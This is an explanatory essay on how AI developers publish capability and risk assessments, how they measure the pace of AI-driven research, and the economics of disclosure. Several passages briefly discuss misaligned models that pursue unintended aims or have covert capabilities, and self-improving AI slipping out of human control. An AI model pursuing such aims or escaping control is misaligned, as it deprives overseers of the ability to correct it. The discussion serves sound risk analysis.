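# How AI developers disclose their own capability and risk assessments, and why

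## What AI developers publish about their own systems

AI developers, the companies that train large AI models, publish assessments of how capable their models are, how fast they are improving and how dangerous they may become. These assessments appear in technical documents released with new models, periodic risk reports, company policies, essays and investor filings. The developer usually runs most of the tests, writes the account and decides what to leave out, and few outsiders can see enough of its work to check the result. Developers also have money, legal exposure and policy goals at stake, so people argue about why the companies publish what they do.

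Around the start of June 2026, Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, announced in two short paragraphs that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a step toward selling shares to the public. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that the company published an essay, *When AI builds itself*, on 4 June. In it, Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that AI might become able to build its own successors sooner than most institutions are ready for, and that people might then find it harder to keep control. The company published a long technical report on a new model on 9 June. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, noted that the timing was "raising some eyebrows". Readers could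 not compare what the company told the public with what it told investors until late October, when the public version of the confidential filing came out.

The essay was about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little or no human direction. Favaro and Clark wrote that Anthropic had not reached this point and that it was not inevitable. Journalists and companies often use the term more loosely. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), for instance, applied it to any case of AI helping to speed up AI research. That is AI research acceleration, which was already under way at Anthropic. By the company's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, though people still chose the problems and judged the results.

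A developer may publish capability and risk assessments for several reasons, and one document can serve more than one of them. The developer may want the public to know what to expect. Investors may pay more for a company whose technology they believe is advancing quickly, and researchers may prefer to work where the work seems important or the employer seems careful. Some laws now require disclosure. A company that has disclosed a danger in advance may also be better able to defend itself if someone sues over it. Lawmakers who read the findings may write rules that the company favors.

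### The documents

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is a developer's report on one model, usually published on the day of release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, is typical of the long recent ones. It covers dangerous capabilities, hacking, behavior toward users, performance on ordinary work and the model's welfare. Anthropic tested several snapshots of the model during training. One snapshot was "helpful-only", without the usual safeguards, because a model that refuses a dangerous task can look less capable than it is.

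Some results are scores that Anthropic compares with a threshold it set itself. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, and Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable. Other results are expert opinions. Of the chemistry experts who tried to plan an attack with the model's help, two found it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and another rated it zero out of four.

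Anthropic ran most of these tests in-house, with some outside testers, and no outside body has to approve the text. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company corrected errors, including figures labeled with the wrong model's name. The readers are customers, researchers, journalists, officials and presumably rivals, though few can read a whole card. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, says its reviewer skipped parts of that 319-page card.

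The tests matter mostly because of what a company has promised to do about the results. Those promises are in its safety framework, a policy that sets out which abilities the developer treats as dangerous and how it will respond when models reach them. A capability threshold is the level of ability, or the speed of progress, that triggers stronger measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another threshold concerns AI research. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier rate, with automation as a plausible main cause.

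Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years of progress into one. If a developer normally triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, the effective scale of training grows ninefold a year, and doubling that rate means 81-fold growth (9 × 9). A company whose researchers each get twice as much done may not have doubled its rate of progress, because progress need not rise in proportion to the work put in. Anthropic clarified this in April 2026, after readers found the earlier wording ambiguous.

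Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it, and the board approves them. About once a year an outside firm is to check whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its judgments were right, so in practice Anthropic decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold.

In a risk report, a developer draws this material together to argue how much catastrophic risk its models pose, covering all its public models and some that only its staff use. Anthropic's framework requires it to publish one every three to six months. Each report must describe the threats, the evidence about the models and the safeguards, and then explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its section on misaligned models (models that pursue aims their makers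 did not intend) on eight numbered claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Claude contributed a review of the argument.

Anthropic's experts draft the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold the company to its mission, normally receive it afterwards. But they must also approve it if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose the risk anyway. Anthropic may redact the public version to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy, or to obey the law, but it must disclose that each redaction exists.

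An outside review is required when a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also require one for all or part of a report, though Anthropic may keep those results private. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of the August report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They worked from the internal report alone, and Anthropic could veto their review but removed nothing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was at first skeptical of these reports but came to think that Anthropic was disclosing a good deal more than it had to, provided it was not silently leaving out the worst.

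Essays and data releases about a company's internal progress follow no template. The company chooses the measures, period and caveats, and no outsider has to check the figures. The intended readers are the public, the press and policymakers. *When AI builds itself* is one example, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published similar pieces. Willison (2026) pointed to two and remarked that one used the abbreviation "RSI" for recursive self-improvement without explaining it. Such essays can still be informative. *When AI builds itself* states that one of its own headline numbers, the growth in code per engineer, almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, though Favaro and Clark did not have to disclose this. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), a yearly self-assessment against the company's charter, is more formal. In its foreword, Daniela Amodei, another co-founder,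 wrote of the company's progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith".

A company files a prospectus, or Form S-1, with the SEC and gives it to investors before first selling shares to the public. Executives write it with lawyers and banks. It must describe the business, its finances and the risks that could harm the company or its shares, and investors can sue over false or misleading statements in it. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk as it prepares* (2026) reports that about 90 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus cover risks. SecurityWeek's *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that one of these risks is that the company's models could develop too quickly for adequate safety measures to keep up.

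SEC staff review a prospectus for compliance with the disclosure rules, and independent accountants audit the financial statements, but neither group tests whether the company's claims about its models are correct. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than company accounts or food supply chains do. They add that a developer that lets assessors see private information can strongly influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the assessors publish.

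### History

The practice began with the model card, a short standard sheet on a model's intended uses, performance and limits, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed in 2019. The format spread widely, but the cards' safety content is uneven. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. All but two had a card, but only about three-quarters of the models had fields specifically about safety. A model's popularity predicted almost nothing about how thorough its card was, and who developed it mattered far more.

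In March 2023, OpenAI expanded the short model card into a long report with its system card for GPT-4, which described how outside experts had tested the model for dangerous abilities before release. The accompanying technical report gave no details of the model's size or training, and OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons. Since then, developers have continued to publish extensively about the dangers of their models while saying little about how they built them.

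In September 2023 Anthropic published the first safety framework. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates the company's pledge not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research center GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and traces laws in California, New York and the European Union partly to these frameworks. Governments had encouraged the trend. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed voluntary commitments to publish such frameworks, name the thresholds at which risk would become intolerable, and hold back a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds.

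Risk reports grew out of the difficulty of telling whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2025) piloted the format in the summer of 2025 with a report on the state of risk. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) conceded on its policy page that it was getting harder to rule out confidently that a model had crossed the AI research threshold of the time, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it liked. Later that month it rewrote the framework, replacing the unconditional pledge with goals, recommendations for the whole industry and regular risk reports. It argued that the overall danger depends on every developer, and that if one company paused, the least careful could take the lead. The first regular report was Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February. METR (2026) reviewed that report's section on automated research and expected Anthropic to revise the public text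 afterwards.

GovAI judged that being honest about constraints is, on balance, better than keeping commitments a company will not follow. That seems fair, but it makes the documents matter more. A promise to stop can protect people who never read the evidence behind it, while a promise to report helps only if the report is candid and someone competent reads it.

### Three kinds of claim

These documents contain claims about what a model can do, how fast models are improving, and how likely serious harm is, though readers often take them to be only about how alarming AI has become. Tests can support a claim about ability fairly directly. A claim about pace requires comparable measurements of many models over time, often combined into a capability index, a single score built from many test results. Harm is harder to estimate because it also depends on the safeguards, who has access, and how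 a model behaves when it has the chance to do damage.

In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic called the new model its strongest yet at hacking. Although it judged that the model was speeding up the company's research only in line with existing trends, it raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe caused by misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low". It said recent incidents during cybersecurity tests had left it less certain about how its models behave.

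Anthropic treats its recent models as past the threshold for helping to make known chemical and biological weapons, but it rates the remaining risk as low because of the safeguards around them. Whether that rating is right depends on how well the safeguards work, which the virology scores don't measure.

Forecasts of AI capability are also misread as predictions of disaster. In May 2026, Clark put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, Axios reported. That forecast is about what AI will be able to do and how soon, and it implies no particular probability of disaster. In the June essay, he and Favaro described one future in which self-improving models solve safety problems that people have not, and another in which small flaws compound from one generation of models to the next until people lose control. They wrote that which of these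 would happen was among the things they were least certain about.

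## How developers measure the speed of their own progress

AI companies have no agreed way to measure the pace of their research. A developer can count what its staff produce, test its models on research tasks, or plot how much each new model improves on the last. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published such figures. They used different measures and reached different conclusions about how much AI was already speeding up their work.

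### Code and research tasks at Anthropic

Anthropic's June essay, *When AI builds itself*, uses the widest range of measures. The best known is Claude's share of the code, which Anthropic puts at more than 80%. Anthropic counted only lines merged into its production codebase, the software the company runs. Before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. Executives have cited 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may be a little low, because the company's system for tracing authorship has gaps and the remainder includes code that other software generated automatically.

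Claude's share of the lines of code does not measure its share of the work, because when code takes little effort to produce, people ask for code they would never have written themselves. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes may well have been worthwhile, but they did not save Anthropic four years of labor, since by the company's own account nobody would otherwise have made them.

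The essay also reports that Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much code as they used to, but it gives two baselines. The introduction compares today's output with that of 2021 to 2025, while the main text compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. Both cannot be exactly right unless the introduction means only the years before 2025. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and rose during 2025, so an average that includes 2025 is higher than the 2024 level, and today's output is a smaller multiple of it. The 2024 baseline is safer to quote because Favaro and Clark use it when they explain the chart.

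Together, the two figures imply that most of the code Claude writes is additional. An engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 would now merge 800, of which Claude would write at least 640. At most 100 of those 640 lines could replace lines the engineer used to type, so at least 540 are additional.

Anthropic called the eightfold figure an overstatement because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In March 2026 it also polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, a list of the organization's less polished research, METR's Thomas Kwa argued that under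 standard economic assumptions an eightfold rise in code implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. The eightfold figure therefore overstates the productivity gain, but the gain is probably still large.

Even a correct figure for the speedup in coding would overstate the speedup in research as a whole. Favaro and Clark cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. If coding takes half of a team's time and becomes eight times faster, the team needs 1/2 + 1/16, or 9/16, of the time it needed before, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast. If coding took no time at all, the team would still be only twice as fast. Anthropic ran into this problem when its staff could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it.

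Counting code also doesn't show whether Claude can do the harder parts of research, so Anthropic had a Claude model grade real working sessions of Claude Code. A session counted as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer is not sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Unlike most benchmarks, this measures real work, but the result depends on one Claude model's grading of another and on what staff asked for that month.

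In a more controlled test, Anthropic gives each model it releases the same task, which is to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warned against reading the result as a real-world training speed-up, because the multiple depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The test compares models fairly, but it covers only work in which someone else has set the goal and scoring is automatic.

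Scores on public benchmarks also call for caution. Favaro and Clark noted that models' scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, had risen from low single digits to near the maximum in two years. But METR found in March 2026 that even when fixes by recent AI agents passed the tests in one version of the benchmark, the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of them.

A model's ability to choose what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a person had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and that of Mythos Preview, released some months later, 64% of the time. With 129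 cases, chance alone could move either figure by eight or nine points, but the comparison between the two models is somewhat more reliable because both faced the same cases.

The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence of improvement between models, but it doesn't show much about whether Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's staff, because the researchers had picked moments when the person went wrong. In a separate set of 127 moments when the person's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

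Anthropic has also let Claude run a whole project. In an April 2026 study, a team of Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

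### From a capability index to an acceleration factor

A capability index measures progress by what the resulting models can do, regardless of how the work was done. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate an ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each benchmark that together best fit the results. This allows models to be compared on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

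Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's model scores. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few results link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

The slope of an index is the number of points it gains per year. Dividing the slope in a recent period by the slope in an earlier one gives an acceleration factor. Take an invented index that gains 10 points a year in 2023 and 2024, then 20 points a year in 2025 and 2026. The factor is 20 divided by 10, or 2. Now suppose that the index had gained only 4 points in 2022. The answer depends on where the analyst starts the baseline and where the analyst ends it:

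| Baseline period | Points a year | Recent period | Points a year | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | 10 | 2025–2026 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 2022–2024 | 8 | 2025–2026 | 20 | 2.5 |
| 2023 | 10 | 2024–2026 | 16.7 | 1.7 |
| 2023–2025 | 13.3 | 2026 | 20 | 1.5 |

A company that had promised to act at a factor of 2 would have to act under two of these choices but not the other two, even though the models and scores are the same.

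Real results vary in the same way. Epoch AI at one point dated the break in its index to April 2024 and found that the best score had risen 1.9 times as fast since then. In another analysis, Epoch AI estimated a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. The first rate is about 2.3 times the second, but this comparison separates models by type as well as by date.

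The measured speed of progress also depends on the choice of tests. Epoch AI looked for the acceleration in four measures. One of them, built from a benchmark called WeirdML V2, followed a single straight line, showing no acceleration. That benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that developers had not aimed their recent training at such conditions.

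METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. Anthropic wrote that this length had been doubling about every four months, down from every seven, which implies that progress sped up by a factor of 1.75. It illustrated the trend with three of its own models, which managed tasks of four minutes in March 2024, about an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. The length grew 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, so on those three points alone, progress slowed. Three models are too few to establish a trend, which is also a reason to be wary when a company's examples suggest acceleration.

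Even if everyone agreed on the dates and the index, the cause of a steeper slope would still be unclear. In the invented example, the company might have doubled its research staff and computing power at the start of 2025. If progress rises in proportion to both, the index would climb by 20 points a year without any help from AI. A single unusually large model could also raise the score for a year, after which the old slope would return.

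Analysts also cannot neatly separate the effects of better methods from those of more computing power. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) points out that some techniques help much only at scale. In Davidson's hypothetical example, one technique makes a smaller training run 1.1 times as efficient and a much larger run four times as efficient. A company that builds a bigger data center could therefore appear to have suddenly improved its methods when it had only applied an old idea at a larger scale.

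Readers raised these objections in November 2026, after METR published a graph of Anthropic's internal index. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, noted that OpenAI's models began improving roughly twice as fast in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning training. Nobody attributed that speedup to AI research assistants, because the agents of the time were not good enough. Anthropic's models showed no similar speedup until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also about doubled. nostalgebraist asked why the same change in training should not explain the later speedup, having reached Anthropic a year or so after OpenAI.

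Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph with different sets of models in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the points also fit a one-time jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one, and part of the apparent doubling would come from a single large model. The graph has too few points to show which reading is right. METR's conclusion that most of the speed-up probably came from AI also drew on internal evidence that Anthropic did not allow it to publish.

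### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

These disputes have practical consequences because the AI research threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy depends partly on how much progress speeds up. The company crosses the threshold if it observes that the rate of progress has doubled, or expects it to, and AI is plausibly much of the reason.

Under the rule about pace, progress has doubled in speed when the invented index rises twice as fast, provided that a point represents the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. If the index gains ten points whenever the effective scale of training grows ninefold, a year of 81-fold growth adds 20 points, twice as many as a year of ninefold growth. If points get easier or harder to gain as scores rise, the slope of the index can overstate or understate how much progress has sped up.

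The word "expects" means that Anthropic can cross the threshold before any chart shows an acceleration. This makes sense for a safety policy, since a company that waited for two clean years of data would learn of the acceleration too late to prepare. It also means the decision depends on a forecast by the company's own staff. Because of the word "plausibly", Anthropic doesn't have to prove that AI caused a speed-up, which would be difficult for the reasons above, but it also cannot dismiss one merely because other causes are possible.

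The threshold's other rule, about a model that could replace Anthropic's researchers, concerns what a model can do, regardless of the pace of progress. A model might be able to do every researcher's job without doubling that pace if a shortage of computing power held back the experiments. AI that only writes code and runs experiments might double the pace while people continued to choose the problems. In November 2026, Anthropic said in its amended prospectus that it had met the threshold because of what it expected. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were already improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

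### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI published a measure that does not depend on benchmarks. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), released on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but considered shared safety measures for the industry more urgent. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not pass each limit until they could better understand and monitor their models.

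Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability that it assigned to "chocolate". If that is 0.5, the loss on this word is the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, about 0.69. If it is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. Repeating this for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text that the model has not seen, and taking the average, gives the log-perplexity:

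log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct token)

N is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower figure is better.

OpenAI tested 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onward, on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. METR left one unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. This means the probability that a typical new model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the change and by about 17% a year after it. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as developers add computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

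The sevenfold factor and the doubling in Anthropic's threshold are not on the same scale. The factor is large and unstable because it comes from dividing by the earlier slope, which was close to zero. If log-perplexity had been falling by 0.030 a year instead of 0.022, the factor would have been 5.2. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI's loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period the models became far more capable, mostly through later stages of training, so the baseline covers years when most of OpenAI's progress did not show up in the loss.

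The break may also have an ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) proposed that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, which let it use the computing power it had accumulated in the meantime. An OpenAI model from around March 2026, known internally as Spud, arrived close to the bend in METR's chart, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw did not claim to know that this explanation was true, but argued that METR should have treated it as the default. That seems right. AI may have helped with the work, but the loss curve would look much the same if people had done it all.

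Loss also depends on a model's training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and each year's public data from 2019 to 2025. Because the training data differed, they compared the models on a set of benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed text. At their largest scale, better data had made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs had made it 3.7 times as efficient. OpenAI's test text is code, so if the company put more code into its recent training data, log-perplexity on that text could fall faster than the models improved in general. Mowshowitz raised further concerns about differences in how models split text into tokens and noted that OpenAI admits its test set is small, but doubted that the bend was only an artifact.

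A developer that tracks only pretraining loss also misses progress from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

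Capability indices may miss changes that show up in loss. In December, METR's researchers tried to explain why OpenAI's loss broke its trend while two capability indices, Epoch AI's and METR's own, did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), they suggested that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. Loss measures the prediction of one token at a time, whereas a model may write thousands to solve a problem. METR presented its explanation as a hypothesis, in a note that had received less review than its usual reports. If the hypothesis is correct, a model can get much better at predicting the next word but gain less from it than an outsider would expect.

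Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, which also falls over time. But Kaplan saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit, because a cap on pretraining would give companies a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, which brings its own safety problems, and they could use the wait to find better ways to train. The two rival companies released the same kind of data within a fortnight, but they disagree about how to use it.

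### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) lists as its first finding no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, meaning across the whole process from an idea to a finished model. Its second finding is that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that AI was writing most of the production code at Google's laboratory, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, but the new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. Google credited this to more computing power and organizational investment.

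Google's 88% and Anthropic's 80% don't contradict each other because they measure different things. Anthropic's figure is the share of lines written by AI, while Google's is the share of changes that a person was involved in. If an engineer tells an AI model what to build and corrects it twice, and the model writes all the code, the work counts toward both figures. Google's figure is more informative about how far the model can work alone. Neither company has published the other's measure for itself.

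Google attributes its above-trend score to more resources, which, as with the invented index, can produce the same rise as AI assistance. The explanation may be correct, but outsiders cannot check it, just as they cannot check a company's claim that AI caused its rise. Google also had less reason than an independent evaluator to look hard for an acceleration, since finding one could mean that its models were closer to a dangerous level of ability.

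A few weeks later, in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, instead described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In the article, the term means AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug successor systems. This describes AI research acceleration, which is a much weaker claim than saying that AI builds its successors alone.

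The interview and the October safety report can both be accurate. AI might contribute a good deal to each new model while the pace of progress stays the same, for example because each advance is harder to find than the last. The situation could also have changed between October and late November. Still, someone who read only the safety report would think that AI had made little difference to the pace, while the interview alone would suggest that AI was driving the company's progress. The article also connects the claim to a faster release schedule, but a company can release models more often without improving the technology any faster, by dividing the same progress into smaller steps.

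### What an outsider can infer

One company's figures can show change if they are measured the same way over time. Anthropic's fixed coding test is good evidence that its models have become much better at that kind of task, and OpenAI's loss data are good evidence that its pretraining began to improve again in 2026. Caveats that weaken a company's own case also deserve some weight. For example, Anthropic voluntarily reported that its models lost four times out of five when the researcher's next move had been a strong one.

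Comparisons between companies are much weaker. The measures have no common scale, so an outsider cannot use 80% of lines, a loss falling seven times as fast as before and a steady internal index to conclude that Anthropic or OpenAI is automating its research faster than Google. Outsiders also do not know which measures a company looked at but did not publish. A large developer tracks many internal numbers, and at any time a few will have doubled and a few will have stayed flat, so it could publish either kind without giving a false figure.

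Public indices such as Epoch AI's help a little, because Epoch AI chooses its own tests and anyone can refit its data. But they cover mainly publicly available models, and they lag behind what the laboratories have. They are also running out of hard enough tests. METR could say only that Mythos Preview managed tasks of at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what its tests could measure. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

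Outsiders can often tell that a developer's models are improving faster, but they lack the data to tell how much of the change is due to AI. Raschka wanted to see OpenAI's loss plotted against the computing power used in training, which would help show whether the company had improved its methods or simply used more computing power. Davidson asked companies to publish data on how they measure algorithmic progress. The number of research staff over time would also help, as would a baseline period that the company fixed before it saw the results.

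## Why a company reveals or withholds what it knows

Developers hold most of the data that outsiders lack. Whether a company publishes that data depends partly on what readers would do with it and partly on what they would conclude if the company said nothing. Economists worked out the basic theory in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly by thinking about sellers, job applicants and share prices.

### When silence counts as bad news

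A seller often gains nothing by keeping quiet about a poor product. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of apples who knows how many are in each box and may not lie. Buyers can see that a box holds up to 100. If the seller says a box contains at least six apples, buyers conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty. By the same reasoning, when Anthropic writes that Claude produces more than 80% of the company's new code, readers should assume the figure is just above 80%.

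Suppose five AI companies are worth $1 billion, $2 billion, $3 billion, $4 billion and $5 billion. Each knows its own value and can prove it for free, but investors cannot tell the companies apart. If all five stay silent, investors will pay the average, $3 billion, for any of them. The companies worth $4 billion and $5 billion then gain by proving their value. The remaining three are worth $2 billion on average, so the $3 billion company discloses too. The last two are worth $1.5 billion on average, so the $2 billion company also discloses. Investors can then work out the weakest company's value from its silence. Economists call this process unraveling.

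In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom reached the same result for a salesman who can leave out facts but cannot misstate them. The buyer assumes that the salesman is hiding only very unfavorable facts, an attitude Milgrom called "extreme skepticism". Grossman's version applies even to a monopolist who will never deal with the same customers again. If the result also held for AI companies, a law against lying would be enough to make them disclose whatever they could easily prove, and governments would not need to require it.

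But the argument works only for claims that someone can check. Grossman contrasted a doctor who names the medical school he attended with one who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. An AI model's score on a public test is like the name of the school, since anyone with access to the model can rerun the test. A company's statement that the risk of catastrophe is "low" is more like the doctor's boast, because there is no agreed way to measure that risk.

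Readers must also know what a company could have told them. In one version of Milgrom's model, the buyer has time to hear only some of the salesman's facts. The salesman reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. If a developer tracks 40 measures of its progress and puts five in an essay, readers should assume that the other 35 were no more impressive than the weakest of the five. But they can do this only if they know the other 35 exist. Milgrom's main model makes the stronger assumption that the buyer can verify a claim to have reported everything, which no outsider can do for an AI company.

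The survey of model cards by Chae and colleagues suggests that people who download AI models do not treat missing safety information as a bad sign. Widely used models from DeepSeek and Mistral include both thinly and thoroughly documented ones, and the cards for Alibaba's popular Qwen models contain fewer safety terms than Meta's and Google's. If users avoided models with missing information, the developers of popular models would have had a strong reason to fill the gaps. Counting safety terms is a rough way to judge a document, though, and investors with billions of dollars at stake may be more suspicious of gaps than people who download a model for free.

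### What stops companies from disclosing

Disclosure is rarely free, because rivals read it too. Economists call the harm that a company suffers when rivals learn from its disclosures a proprietary cost. In 1983 Robert Verrecchia showed that even a fixed cost can stop the unraveling partway. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of notes for a Stanford course, gives the condition for the company that is just indifferent between disclosing and staying silent:

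T − c = average value of all companies worth T or less

T is that company's value and c is the cost of disclosure. The left side is what the company would keep if it disclosed, and the right side is what investors pay for a silent company. Suppose disclosure costs each of the five companies $1.25 billion. The table shows the unraveling until it stops, in billions of dollars.

| Companies still silent | Price of a silent company | Strongest silent company | What it would keep if it disclosed | Its choice |
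|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 5 | 3.75 | Disclose |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.75 | Disclose |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.75 | Stay silent |

The companies worth $1 billion, $2 billion and $3 billion stay silent, and investors pay $2 billion for each. Silence is still a bad sign, but investors can no longer tell whether a silent company is the worst of the five or an average one.

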